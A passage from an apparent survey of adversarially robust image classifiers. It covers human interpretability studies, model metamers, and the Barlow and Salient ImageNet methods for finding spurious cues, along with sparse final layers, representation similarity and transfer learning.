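Photographs were still far more helpful than optimised images for every network, including the robust one. With photographs as the guide, all nine networks scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not significant. Robust training therefore mainly improved the optimised images. It did not make the units much easier to understand by other means, which casts some doubt on the idea that robust units are simpler in general.

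The experiment used an adapted version of Olah and colleagues' recipe for each network, rather than the plain gradient ascent that Engstrom and colleagues used on their robust network. It also sampled units from layers throughout the network, not just the last representation. It therefore does not show how informative the best-known pictures of robust units are.

All these scores come from photographs with extreme activations. In a harder version, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the strong photograph from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. For the standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, people guided by optimised images then performed close to chance. Accuracy also fell sharply when the guides were photographs. The theorem points to the same problem, since knowing a function's extremes gives little information about its values in between.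 The researchers did not repeat this version with the robust network.

Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret. ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, was harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) extended the comparison to 835 networks by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar images look to people. The automated score reproduced the human ranking of the nine networks, and it tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones of the same architecture, so part of the robust ResNet-50's advantage could reflect this trend.

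### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Other experiments with people examine what a network ignores. A metamer is an image that differs physically from another but looks the same to an observer. The idea comes from the study of human vision, where, as *MAME* (2025) recounts, Freeman and Simoncelli used it to test a model of the middle stages of visual processing. A model metamer is an image optimised by representation inversion to produce the same activations as a photograph in any chosen layer of a network.

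If the network and a person ignore the same things, the person should recognise the metamer. A metamer that looks like noise is still a correct and useful visualisation, because it shows that the network treats that noise like the photograph.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than a dozen image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their results. Participants sorted metamers into 16 classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and their accuracy on these was near chance. The result was the same for audio metamers of two networks that recognise spoken words.

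The researchers then compared several ways of training networks, including training without labels, training on stylised photographs and adversarial training. Adversarial training improved recognition the most, but it did not close the gap between networks and people. Because participants judged the images, rather than the researchers, this result supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that robust representations are closer to human vision. The remaining gap also shows that robust networks still ignore some things that people notice.

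The way researchers search for matching images affects how human-like a network seems. Nanda and colleagues found in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) that different loss functions for generating the images can lead to very different conclusions.

The linear unit with weights $u + 3v$ shows why. The unit's activation had to rise by 20 to match the target's, and any change $au + bv$ with $a + 3b = 20$ achieves this exactly. Plain gradient descent gives $2u + 6v$, which is mostly checkerboard. A search that favours smooth images gives something close to $20u$, which looks like the target. A search that favours images unlike the target could give about $6.7v$, which contains only checkerboard.

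A robust unit whose weights are just $u$ fixes the smooth part at $20u$ but does not respond to the checkerboard. A search that rewards strange images could therefore add any amount of checkerboard without affecting the match. Plain gradient descent adds none, because the checkerboard has no effect on the activation. So robust inversions look natural partly because nothing pushed the search towards unnatural images. Comparing robust and standard networks still has value, but the search has to be the same for both, and the result applies to that kind of search.

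*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) shows how much the search method matters in real networks. It searches without gradients for images that a network treats like the original photograph, and finds ones much further from that photograph than metamers are. For late layers of a standard network, other networks used as observers in place of people recognised these images far more often than the metamers. The usual gradient search must therefore miss some recognisable images that a standard network treats alike. People might not agree with the observer networks, though, since networks can share features that people do not notice.

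*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) optimises one image to match several networks, switching between them every few steps. It confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that ensembles of standard or robust networks can produce natural-looking ones. The paper attributes this to shared metamers depending on what the task requires rather than on one network's peculiarities. If so, an ensemble's images are a poor guide to any single member, because each member's peculiarities are part of how it classifies.

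### Small changes that people notice

The tests so far check whether people can make sense of a network's images, but researchers can also test whether a network predicts what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to compute small-norm changes to photographs, each meant to make the picture look like it belonged to a particular other category. They then asked people what they saw.

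The image changes from robust networks strongly affected the categories that people reported, and in the intended direction, while those from standard networks did not. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes from robust networks "wormholes" because they lead from one perceived category to a very different one nearby in image space.

This is stronger evidence about robust gradients than pictures that simply look meaningful, because the network had to predict an effect on people and the prediction could have failed. However, the evidence concerns class scores near photographs, not single units or searches that start from noise, so it does not answer the sanity check.

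Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, because a robust network is an imperfect model of human vision and may miss image changes that would alter what people see. They also leave open whether every photograph has a small change of this kind, and whether such changes could make a photograph look like any category.

The result also complicates the definition of an adversarial perturbation, under which people should still see the original object. A small norm does not guarantee this. If the training budget allows a change that makes people see a cat instead of a dog, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore that change and keep labelling the picture a dog.

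## Using robust features to find a classifier's errors and spurious cues

If people can recognise from a picture what usually activates a robust unit, they can use that unit to describe the photographs on which a classifier fails. The picture need not explain everything about the unit. Accuracy over a whole test set hides patterns in these failures. For example, a network might recognise most plates but miss the empty ones. Finding this out normally requires people to label everything else in the photographs by hand, such as food, water or dog collars. The units of a robust network can replace many of these labels, since each unit produces a number for how strongly a photograph activates it.

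### From a list of errors to a named cue

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a method built on this idea. Barlow can inspect any classifier, but its features come from a separate ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

1. Collect the images of one class. Grouping them by true label shows which members of the class the classifier misses, and grouping them by predicted label shows which images it wrongly puts there.
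2. Run the images through the robust network and record the 2,048 coordinates of its representation.
3. Note whether the inspected classifier got each image right, and keep the 20 coordinates with the most mutual information about this.
4. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts the errors. Each split compares one coordinate with a threshold.
5. Keep the groups at the ends of the tree that have an unusually high error rate and contain a good share of all the errors.
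6. Visualise the coordinates that define these groups and ask people to name them.

The visualisation shows the photographs that activate the unit most, then heat maps of where in each photograph the unit responds, and finally a feature attack, which changes the same photographs by gradient ascent to raise the unit's activation. Each part can clarify what the previous one leaves unclear. In one example, the photographs all showed sky, water and ground, and the heat maps highlighted the ground. In another, the heat maps covered a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, and the feature attack amplified the limbs and tail.

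In one example, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the training photographs labelled "purse". The tree split these photographs on coordinate 1456, which seemed to respond to buckles. When its activation was below 0.3641, the error rate was 41.79%, and this group contained 64.09% of the errors. The group therefore held about 47% of the purses ($0.6409 \times 0.3085 / 0.4179$), and the error rate among the rest was about 21%, which suggests that purses without a visible buckle were about twice as likely to be misclassified.

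A tree like this would look useless by the usual measures, because neither group has an error rate above 50% and the tree would never predict an error. Singla and colleagues instead average the groups' error rates, weighting each by its share of the errors:

$$0.6409 \times 0.4179 + 0.3591 \times 0.2102 \approx 0.343.$$

The further this figure lies above the overall error rate of 0.3085, the more the tree has concentrated the errors.

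Singla and colleagues call the buckle an overemphasised feature because it is part of the purse. Other cues, such as the greenery around a monastery or a dog's collar, were spurious because they are not part of the object. The error rate for monasteries rose from 38.61% to 63.45% when there was little greenery. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.93% of the time overall and 31.84% of the time when the dog wore no collar. Possible remedies include adding photographs of monasteries in other surroundings or covering some of the buckles during training.

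Barlow calculates the error rates on the same images it used to fit the tree, which can exaggerate them, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points between two groups of over 600 purses. A bigger problem is that the results are correlations. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer or further from the camera, and those differences could cause the errors. Singla and colleagues say that the method needs causal tests, particularly when it uses robust features to debug a standard network.

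### Whether people agree on the names

Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 of these visualisations to crowd workers, usually five workers for each. For more than 800 of them, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 out of 5. When asked which part helped most, workers chose the heat maps in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18% and both in 32%.

Workers can find a unit easy to describe and still describe it incorrectly. The paper lists one unit for the class "scuba diver" as easy, but workers' descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Unlike participants in the prediction experiments of Borowski and colleagues, the workers could not check their answers against the unit's response to new photographs.

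Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also tried Barlow on a robust ResNet-50. Each inspected two classes, and ten could describe the features for both. One participant concluded that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. The participants' most common plan for fixing the errors was to collect more data, but the study did not test whether their fixes would work. The first class each participant inspected also came from a list that crowd workers had found easy.

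### Cues that help for the wrong reason

Barlow can only find cues that are related to errors. If every photograph of a drake shows water, a network can recognise drakes by the water and make no mistakes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore looked for the units that matter most to a class, whether or not the classifier makes errors on it. They scored unit $j$ for class $i$ by its average contribution to the robust network's class score,

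$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation over images the robust network assigns to the class and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight in the final layer. They took the five highest-scoring units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class.

Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, with heat maps and feature attacks, next to a definition and examples of the class. They decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core. An earlier version of the task had defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Under that definition, workers labelled a dog's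 limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog.

The workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 units as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Most of the 232 classes had very high or very low accuracy, so this proportion is not an estimate for all of ImageNet.

Workers also had to explain their answers. They mentioned the "highlighted" regions of the heat maps more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" images from the feature attack only 29 times. The instructions told them to use the amplified images only when the highlighted region covered several objects, which partly explains the difference. Still, both studies suggest that heat maps contribute more than optimised images, although robust networks are best known for the optimised images.

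Singla and Feizi extended each unit's label to the 65 images that activated it most among the class's training images. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers agreed that the heat maps showed the same thing in the images with the highest and lowest activations in this set. The resulting dataset contains 52,521 images with approximate masks for core and spurious regions.

### Adding noise to the suspected cue

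These masks make it possible to test any classifier. Singla and Feizi added Gaussian noise $z$ in proportion to the mask $m$,

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

so the noise is strong where the unit responds and weak elsewhere. With $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still see what the image shows.

A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drakes correctly. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, but noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

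Part of these drops in accuracy may come from the noise itself, because standard networks handle noise badly wherever it is in the image. Comparing the effect of noise in different regions within the same class reduces this problem, and Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they matched the average size of the noise. But if a bird's head is still visible through the noise, the network may still be able to use it, so a small drop does not show that the network ignores the head.

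A stricter test is to show the classifier the cue without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found spurious features in ImageNet that were enough on their own to make a classifier predict the class. They released a dataset for testing other classifiers and a correction, SpuFix, that reduces dependence on these features without retraining the network.

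The masks can also guide training. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) used a larger version of the dataset and added random noise outside the core regions while training ResNet-50s. This raised accuracy on images with noise in the spurious regions by 7.21% over the baseline. Adding a penalty based on saliency maps raised the gain to 11.84% and slightly improved clean accuracy.

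### Final layers with few features

Another way to make a classifier easier to inspect is to limit how many features it uses. A ResNet-50's final layer gives each class 2,048 weights, far too many to examine. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the feature extractor fixed and replaced this layer with one in which most weights are zero. They used the elastic net, which for predicting a single number $y$ from features $X$ minimises

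$$\frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big).$$

The sum of absolute weights, $\|\beta\|_1$, produces the zero weights. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, all variables have variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated with each other. A feature whose correlation with $y$ is 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.4, and one whose correlation is 0.05 gets a weight of exactly zero.

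The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with all the features, with only the ten largest weights per class, and with everything except those ten.

| Network | Final layer | All features | Top ten only | Without top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Robust, ℓ2 3.0 | Dense | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Robust, ℓ2 3.0 | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

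Sparse layers reduce accuracy by less than 2 points on both the standard and the robust network. With ten features per class, however, the standard network keeps 97% of its sparse accuracy, while the robust network keeps only 76%. Robust features may be easier to visualise, but predicting a class accurately takes more of them.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the robust network's outputs. Participants saw pictures of five features for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, compared with 33.33% for random guessing. With the sparse layer, they were still right 57.33% of the time when the correct photograph showed a different class, so they were not just guessing the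 class and picking its photograph.

The experiment had no standard network for comparison, so it shows the value of sparsity but not of robust training. The sparse layer's advantage came from using about 39 features per class, which meant that five pictures covered much more of it than of the dense layer.

The sparse layer also helped explain the robust network's mistakes. For about a quarter of them, setting one feature to zero corrected the answer. Participants said the picture of this feature matched the misclassified photograph 70.70% of the time, compared with 16.63% for a random feature.

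### Explaining one network with another's features

Barlow and Salient ImageNet usually take features from a robust network and use them to explain a standard one, which works only if the two networks rely on similar cues. Singla and colleagues suggest treating the features as descriptions of the data, not necessarily as part of the classifier. Used this way, the features can identify groups of images with high error rates, because the standard network's errors are real wherever the descriptions come from, but they do not show that the standard network uses the cues they describe.

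Barlow's results suggest that the match is only partial. With images grouped by true label and a single split per class, it searched for groups that had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above average and contained at least 20% of the errors. It found such a group for 97.7% of classes when it inspected a robust ResNet-50, but for only 59.6% when it inspected a standard one. Three levels of splits raised the standard network's share to 90.0%. Robust networks make more errors, which makes the 10-point threshold easier to reach, but Barlow's trees also scored better on the robust network among classes with similar error rates.

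The cues for a class can also differ between the standard and robust networks. The best split for tiger cats was a close-up face for the standard network and a green background for the robust one. In Salient ImageNet, the unit that contributed most to the robust network's "bullet train" score was spurious, but adding noise to its region reduced the number of photographs the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly by only one out of 65. The same test on a spurious unit for the class "wok" reduced the number by 30 out of 65.

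Evidence also suggests that different models rely on the same spurious cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang and Moayeri, 2022) sorted the images of each class by how strongly they activated units labelled as spurious, then measured how much accuracy fell from the images with the strongest cues to those with the weakest. The same classes tended to have large drops across 89 varied models. However, a photograph without the usual surroundings may also be hard for other reasons, such as an odd angle, which would affect all the models.

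Studies that compare representations directly give mixed answers, partly because they measure different things. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' activations for the same images, with each unit's average subtracted, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representations are, and equals 1 if one is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) used it to test whether two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. The test alters images so that one network's representation stays the same, then uses CKA to compare the other network's representations of the original and altered images.

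The linear units from earlier sections show how two networks can respond almost identically to photographs yet be insensitive to different image changes. Photographs hardly vary along the checkerboard $v$, so the responses of the standard unit $u + 3v$ and the robust unit $u$ correlate at 0.9995. But adding $3u - v$ to an image leaves the standard unit's activation unchanged and raises the robust unit's by 3.

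Model stitching shows a similar split. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a small trained connection, to test whether the combination still works. Balogh and Jelasity found in 2023 that robust and standard networks were similar by this test, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). When the 2025 paper made the test sensitive to what each network ignores, pairs of robust networks were consistently more similar than any other pairs.

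Findings about one robust network may apply better to other robust networks than to standard ones. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found that layers of different networks became more alike as the training budget grew. But *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that ordinary similarity on unaltered images did not rise with robustness on every dataset, although what it calls mechanistic similarity did. Using similarity measures other than CKA hardly changed the results.

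Barlow is better suited to finding errors on ordinary photographs, because agreement on photographs matters most for that task. But a robust network may have no unit for the fine patterns that standard networks learned from Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled images, so Barlow can miss such patterns however good the visualisation is. Moayeri and colleagues found that robust networks rely more on backgrounds, which suggests that Barlow could also attribute errors to backgrounds that the standard network hardly uses. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the heat maps can miss cues with no particular location, such as a person's gender.

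Wong and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate experiment by inspecting the units of a standard ResNet-50. Participants looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same unit and described what the photographs had in common. The researchers then edited some of these shared patterns into other images. Adding a chain-link fence made the network with the sparse layer classify an image as "ballplayer", and adding water made it classify an image as "snorkel". A cue found with a robust network is only a hypothesis about the standard network until it is tested, and the same kind of edit could test it.

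### Transfer to new tasks

Robust features can also be useful without anyone interpreting them. In transfer learning, a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on 12 datasets. They tested two methods, training only a new linear classifier on fixed features and retraining the whole network.

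| Dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Whole network, standard | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
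| Mean of all 12 | 68.46% | 73.61% | 86.58% | 87.33% |

Robust features did better than standard ones, even though the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet. With fixed features, the average gain was 5.2 points, but it falls to 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. Retraining the whole network almost removed the difference. The best robust networks were also better starting points than the standard one for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

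The robust figures come from the best training budget for each dataset, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the others. The strongly robust networks used in Barlow and Salient ImageNet therefore don't usually transfer best.

Image size probably explains part of this. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into about 49, which multiplies the ℓ2 distance between two images by about 7. A difference of 0.5 becomes 3.5, which is larger than the changes a network with a budget of 3 was trained to ignore. Salman and colleagues shrank the images in the other datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, and the effect of the budget then looked much as it did on CIFAR. Strong robustness seems to do little harm when the new task depends on coarse differences, but it removes details needed to tell similar aircraft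 or birds apart.

Adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained on stylised photographs on every dataset in the comparison. Both kinds learn to ignore texture, so a preference for shape does not explain the gains from adversarial training. Among six architectures trained with a perturbation budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, so better robust training should improve transfer further.
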